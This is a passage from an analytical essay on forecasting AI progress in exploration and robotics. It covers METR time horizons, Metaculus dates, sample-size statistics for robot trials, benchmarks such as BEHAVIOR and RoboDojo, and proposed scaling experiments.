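A hundred hours is 21.6 million frames, about a ninth of the usual Atari training budget. That limit made the game a severe test of exploration in 2020, but the test is much less clear now because a language model may have been trained on complete walkthroughs. The author guarded against this problem for the SAT by allowing fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, but set no such limit on writing about Montezuma's Revenge. A system could therefore satisfy the condition by following memorised instructions, with almost no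 exploring. Astra's Portal set-up, however, would break the rule about using only the screen, since it supplied the character's position.

In August 2025, the median date on the Metaculus question Anthony wrote was 19 April 2027. It was 23 June 2028 in June 2026, then moved earlier, to 3 September 2027, by late October. The middle half of the forecast then ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. The first date had passed, so forecasters gave about a one-in-four chance that a qualifying system had already appeared. Much of the remaining uncertainty must concern who will run the tests and how the judges will interpret the rules. The date is therefore a weak guide to when agents will learn unfamiliar environments by exploring them, and an even weaker guide to when robots will do so.

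### Software tasks that take people hours

The strongest evidence against the route from games to reality comes from software work. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, times skilled people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. It fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how fast that chance falls for longer tasks. At $t=h$ the chance is one half, so METR calls $h$ the 50% time horizon. If $\beta$ were 1, a model with a horizon of four hours would complete 80% of one-hour tasks.

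METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). In the spring of 2026, METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That is at least a 270-fold increase in about three years, or a doubling every four to five months. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating a horizon requires enough tasks around that length and longer, including some that the model fails, so a reported horizon of 30 hours would show little more than that the horizon is long.

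Developers trained these models on text and code, then on tasks with checkable answers. None of the models progressed from Atari through harder console games to software engineering, so Bellemare's stepping stones were not necessary for digital work. Games still contributed indirectly, through reinforcement learning.

The growth in METR's time horizons is weaker evidence of progress in the four abilities than it appears. A model can finish a 16-hour task by keeping good notes, and METR's measure doesn't show whether it would do the next such task any better. The tasks also have results that somebody can score, so the growth is consistent with Marcus's expectation that current models do best where answers are easy to verify.

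### Forecasts for physical work

The same curve is a poor basis for forecasts about robots, because the time a person needs is a reasonable guide to the difficulty of a programming task but not of a physical one. Pushing a bag of flour across a counter takes a person two seconds, yet only the RoboJEPA models with the most training managed it. Failed attempts also have far less serious consequences in software than in the physical world.

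Suppose a robot could already complete one-minute household tasks in half of its attempts, which is a generous assumption. For it to handle tasks that fill an eight-hour day with the same success rate, the length of task it can complete would have to double about nine times. That would take about three years if each doubling took four months, or nine years if each took a year. The robot studies so far don't establish either doubling time.

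Few forecasts made in 2026 are specifically about robots, and most AGI forecasts don't separate physical work from other tasks. The closest Metaculus forecast is for its harder question about the first "general AI system", which requires a robot to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, in addition to tests of conversation, knowledge and programming. In late October, the median was 8 November 2030, with the middle half of forecasts between March 2028 and October 2036. A year earlier, the median had been June 2033.

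Because one system has to pass every test, the forecast date is an upper bound for the robot test, and some robot might assemble the model car well before then. But building a model from a box of known parts on a clear table is closer to the prepared tabletop tests than to tidying a stranger's kitchen, so the forecast doesn't cover that kind of housework.

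## Experiments that would show whether the methods scale

Forecasts about robots would be better supported if researchers measured scaling directly. Most robot results so far come from one system at one size, tested on tasks its developers chose. Such results would be much more convincing if they met four requirements.

Researchers should choose the test environments in advance and hold them out, so that nobody can tune a system to them or drop the awkward ones later. The developers should declare how much experience and human help the system had. In *RoboHarness* (2026), for example, a person wrote a procedure for each household task into the robot's instructions. That is a legitimate way to run a robot, but it takes more human work with every new task. Researchers should also test a control that has the same model, data and fine-tuning and lacks only the method under test. They should record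 a prediction before the largest run. RoboJEPA came close to doing this, although its formula was selected partly using the large models.

### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose a robot completes 60% of its tasks without a method and 70% with it. The number of trials needed in each arm of the experiment is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

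where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.65. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, which limits how often chance alone would look like a real difference. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning that the experiment would detect a true difference of this size four times in five. The answer is about 356 trials per arm, the figure that *Physical AI* (2026) also gives, or 712 in total. If each took 6.6 minutes, the average for household tasks in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), one robot would need 78 hours, not counting the time to reset the room.

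Larger differences take far fewer trials to detect. Telling 40% from 70% takes 42 trials per arm, while telling 60% from 65% takes about 1,470.

Robot papers typically run too few trials to distinguish methods with similar success rates. *PhAIL* (2026) puts the usual number at 10 to 20. With 20 trials of each method, an experiment has only about a one in ten chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70%. According to *RoboLab* (2026), ten trials leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the true rate is near 50%, and 100 trials reduce it to about ten. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives the example of one policy that succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts and another that succeeded in 11 of 17. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, those results leave about an 11% chance that the second policy is at least as good.

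A team at the Toyota Research Institute runs 50 physical trials per task for each policy and condition, and 200 in simulation. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) quotes the team's warning that "there is significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

Even 356 trials are enough only if they are independent. If a robot makes $m$ attempts in each room, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same room, the number needed becomes

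$$n_{\text{rooms}}=n\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

With ten attempts per room and a correlation of 0.2, each arm needs 997 trials in about 100 rooms. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* likewise argues that the number of unfamiliar objects matters more than the number of attempts.

Researchers can run fewer trials by analysing results as they arrive, but checking every day and stopping when the results look good would produce far too many false positives. A sequential test allows early stopping without raising the error rate. *Physical AI* describes one that reduced the number of trials by up to 32%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such tests to graded scores, which give credit for partial progress and so provide more information per attempt.

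### What current robot evaluations measure

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared seven policies on one type of robot arm at seven institutions. In each of 612 comparisons, an evaluator arranged a scene, made up a task and ran two policies without knowing which was which. The evaluators then ran the other five policies on each task to create a reference ranking, for a total of 4,284 attempts. A ranking based on about 100 of the paired comparisons matched the reference more closely than one from a conventional test of 17 tasks, with 44 attempts per policy.

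Developers can't prepare for a task that an evaluator invents on the day, which is a strength. But Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that letting evaluators choose scenes makes it hard to change only one condition, such as the camera angle. Some teams have also exploited the system. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that they volunteered to assess policies and then left assigned evaluations unfinished. The leaderboard now flags policies with few results.

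In the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a simulated two-armed robot has to complete 100 household tasks in seven scenes. Every team receives the same 20,000 demonstrations, totalling 1,950 hours. The main measure is the Q-score, which BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* defines as the fraction of a task's goals that the robot achieves. The 2025 winner completed 12.4% of its attempts and had a Q-score of about 0.26 on held-out versions of 50 tasks, according to Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge*.

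Scores have risen sharply since then. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reports complete success in 45.4% of attempts and a Q-score of 0.641 on the public versions of all 100 tasks. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) reports 27.3% and 0.446, which put the team ninth. Both groups measured their own scores. The rules of the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) forbid teams from picking the best of several runs, and the organisers test the top few entries on hidden versions of the tasks before deciding the final ranking.

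In the 2025 competition, the hidden versions of each known task differed in the objects' initial state and the robot's starting pose, according to the website Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents. Since each task comes with 200 demonstrations, a high score shows that a robot can cope with a new layout, but it is little evidence of how quickly the robot could learn an unfamiliar chore.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that. It describes 42 simulated tasks, each attempted 50 times, and 18 tasks on physical robots, each attempted ten times. Eight of the simulated tasks have goals that are absent from the benchmark's training data, although the skills they need are present. *XPolicyLab* (2026) reports that the best policy on 4 August completed 14.9% of the simulated attempts. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* cites a more recent comparison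 in which GPT-6 Astra ranked above 40 public policies but still had trouble with precise and fast movements.

The table compares the three evaluations.

| Evaluation | Attempts per policy | Best result | What is held out | Shared training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboArena (2025) | 612 physical | Ranking only | Scenes and tasks, chosen on the day | None required |
| BEHAVIOR (2026) | 1,000 simulated | 45.4%, self-reported | Layouts of known tasks | 200 demonstrations per task |
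| RoboDojo simulation (2026) | 2,100 simulated | 14.9% among public policies in August | Layouts and eight tasks | 100 demonstrations per training task |

All three accept models pretrained on other data, so the shared demonstrations are only part of the experience that produced a score. None requires a control without the method or a prediction made in advance.

Other physical tests have produced higher scores than RoboDojo's simulation. RoboChallenge has 30 tasks on several robots, according to *A1* (2026). On 11 of them, all on one type of arm, *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports a success rate of 33.6%, compared with 12.7% for π0.5. The Shanghai group tested 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings, with 20 attempts at each task. Its action model succeeded in 139 of 240 attempts and π0.5 in 64. Chance variation between attempts can't explain a difference that large, but 12 tasks are a small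 sample of housework.

A success rate means little by itself. π0.5, for example, completed 6.9% of attempts on RoboDojo's simulated tasks, 12.7% on the RoboChallenge tasks and 26.7% on the Shanghai group's tasks. Differences in fine-tuning may explain some of the variation, but much of it probably comes from the difficulty of the tests. Scaling is easier to judge if researchers run the same test on several sizes of the same system.

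### Few-shot learning: measuring the whole curve

Larchenko's team ran something quite close to a few-shot experiment. It let GPT-6 Astra practise on training versions of household tasks, where it could watch human demonstrations, save and restore the scene, and check which goals it had met. The team then froze Astra's notes and conversation, and a fresh copy attempted the test versions without those privileges. On 14 tasks it averaged a Q-score of 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the team's learned policy. But the two systems had different tools and prior knowledge, and the team had chosen the tasks partly because Astra did better on them in trials. Testing a copy of Astra with the same tools but no practice would help to show what the practice added.

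A fuller experiment would give each system 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 attempts at a task, freeze it, and then score a single attempt at a new version. If $S(k)$ is the success rate after $k$ attempts, the gain from practice is

$$G(k)=S(k)-S(0)$$

Suppose a small model's success rate rises from 20% to 40% after eight attempts, while a large model's rises from 60% to 65%. The large model is more useful, but it gained less from practice. Its higher starting point doesn't fully explain the difference, because it eliminated only an eighth of its failures while the small model eliminated a quarter.

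People outside the laboratory should write the tasks after the models' training cutoff. With one scored attempt per task, about 360 computer tasks in programs written for the test would be enough to detect a ten-point difference. A robot test might be limited to 42 household tasks, which could detect only differences of about 30 points or more. Some tasks should require the robot to find hidden information by experiment, such as the task in *RoboQuest* (2026) of finding out which legs of a stand are too short. The control is the same model with its memory erased between attempts.

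The researchers would repeat the test with models that had trained on more and more kinds of task. *Openpi Comet* (2025), by the runner-up in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, found that this variety made robots succeed at rare tasks. If models with larger training collections needed fewer attempts to reach a set score, including on the least familiar tasks, that would support scaling. If only their first attempt improved and practice added no more than before, that would count against it.

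Subtracting $S(0)$ doesn't fully remove the effect of prior knowledge, because a first attempt may only trigger recall of that knowledge. A model trained on many coffee-machine manuals may need only one look at the buttons. Each task should have a second version with unusual rules, such as a machine that starts when its lid opens. If practice helps much less on these versions, the improvement on the originals probably came more from recall than from learning.

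### Continual learning: six months beside two copies

A test of continual learning could place one assistant or robot at each of 48 similar homes or offices for six months, all starting with the same model. At 16 sites the system would keep updating its weights, at 16 the weights would stay frozen, and at 16 the developers would retrain the model every two months on the old and new data combined. Every system would keep written notes, so the three groups would differ only in whether and how their weights change.

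Once a month, with learning switched off, the researchers would measure three things:

- **Old skills:** success at tasks that the original model could do on the first day.
- **New skills:** success at tasks that have come up at that site since then.
- **Speed of learning:** the number of attempts a copy of the system needs to learn a fresh task, compared with the original model.

The site is the right unit to count, because a job left half done affects the next one. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory benchmark without resets, warns that treating the jobs in one run as independent would underestimate the uncertainty. If average scores vary between sites with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10 percentage points, detecting a difference $\delta$ of 10 points takes

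$$n\approx\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx 16$$

sites per arm.

Continual learning would pass if the learning systems increased their lead over the frozen ones each month, lost no more than an agreed five points on old skills, and still learned new tasks as fast as the original system. It would fail if the frozen systems did equally well using their notes, or if retraining gave better results for the same total cost.

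Passing would still leave some doubt about loss of plasticity, because a robot that learned one task a day would face only about 180 in six months, whereas the networks in the photograph test declined over thousands of tasks. Prior knowledge could also bias the result in favor of the frozen systems. If the original model can already do almost everything people ask of it, there will be little to learn. The new-skills test therefore needs facts and habits specific to one site, such as how to open a particular sticky drawer.

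### Self-supervised learning: a sealed forecast for unseen buildings

RoboJEPA's scaling law forecasts prediction error, but a buyer wants to know how often the robot will succeed. Researchers could train models with increasing amounts of computation on the same video, give each the same robot fine-tuning, and fit a curve to their success rates $p$ in unfamiliar buildings:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b\log_{10}C$$

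where $C$ is the number of training operations, and $a$ and $b$ set the height and steepness of the curve. Suppose success is 20% at $10^{20}$ operations, 31% at $10^{21}$ and 45% at $10^{22}$. The curve then predicts 60% at $10^{23}$. The researchers would publish the formula, the forecast and its margin of error before training the largest model, and someone else would choose the buildings.

With 356 independent attempts, researchers could measure a true success rate of 60% to within about five percentage points. A result of 58% would support the forecast, while 45% would count strongly against it, even if the model's prediction error had fallen as expected. They should also publish forecasts for individual tasks, since some skills may appear suddenly.

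The smaller models need accurate measurements too, which makes simulation appealing. NVIDIA says that policies rank in much the same order on its simulated RoboLab benchmark as on RoboArena. Simulated rankings could help researchers choose a training method, but even a correct ranking doesn't show how often the best policy will succeed in a real building.

The control would be networks of the same sizes trained only on the robot data. If their success rose just as steeply with size, the improvement would come from size and not from self-supervised video. If the models start with language training, that could also explain some of the improvement, because larger models learn more about kitchens from text. Giving the control networks the same language training would partly control for this. The video may also include the test buildings or near-copies of them, so the buildings should be private,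 and some should come from regions missing from the training footage.

### Intrinsic motivation: exploring before anyone names a task

*GameBoyWorlds* already withholds the tasks while agents explore, but only in games. In robot experiments, agents usually get more information about the task. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), agents knew each of six simulated BEHAVIOR tasks from the start and had pictures of someone completing it. They had 128 episodes to explore each task before the researchers froze the agents' work and tested it.

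A stricter test would leave robots in a real kitchen or workshop without external rewards or instructions. One group would explore with an intrinsic reward and another at random. For comparison, people would steer a third group through useful activities for the same number of hours, and a fourth group would have no preparation. Before the robots started, people who didn't know how they would explore would write a list of tasks and seal it. Afterwards, every robot would get the same small amount of practice on each task.

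The researchers would run the experiment with 5, 20 and 80 hours of preparation, using different rooms each time. The intrinsic reward would look promising if its advantage over random exploration stayed the same or grew with more hours. If preparation helped both groups equally, or the robots with the intrinsic reward stopped improving after the first few hours, the reward would not be scaling.

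An hour of demonstrations may well teach a robot more than an hour of exploration, but demonstrations use a person's time throughout. If 80 hours of exploration teach the robot as much as 20 hours of demonstrations, exploration saves human time only when the robot needs less than 15 minutes of help, including resets, per hour of exploration.

If a language model suggests what to try, its suggestions will probably include much of the sealed list, because its training data describes what people do in kitchens. The random group should therefore choose at random from the same model's suggestions. That would isolate the effect of the reward, but both groups would still benefit from the model's prior knowledge. Testing them in a workshop full of unfamiliar equipment as well would show how much they depend on that knowledge.

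### Transfer: games against real video

To test whether training on game recordings helps robots, researchers could train one copy of a model on those recordings, a second on equal hours of real video with the same number of updates, and a third on neither. They would then fine-tune all three identically on robot demonstrations and test them on the same held-out tasks.

Comparing three arms means testing three pairs, which raises the risk of a false positive. Dividing the 5% significance level by three to correct for this raises the number of attempts needed to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one to about 475 per arm, or 1,425 in all. D2E's physical trial had 30 attempts per model. Because training results vary by chance, each arm should also include several training runs, for example five with 95 attempts each, though five runs is still a small sample.

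The case for scaling would be strong if game training beat no extra training by a margin that grew as the hours increased from 100 to 300 to 1,000, and weak if the margin stayed the same or disappeared. If training on real video helped as much as training on games, the benefit could come from extra training on almost any moving pictures, and robot developers would have no particular reason to choose games.

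The game recordings would also include key presses, which have no equivalent in most real video. Repeating the game arm without the key presses would show how much they contribute.

Prior knowledge is harder to remove here than in any other experiment. A large pretrained model was probably trained on game footage and players' guides, so even the copy with no extra training has learned something from games, which could hide a real benefit of the extra training. Researchers could train a small model from scratch on data without games, but the result might not apply to the large models that robot developers use.
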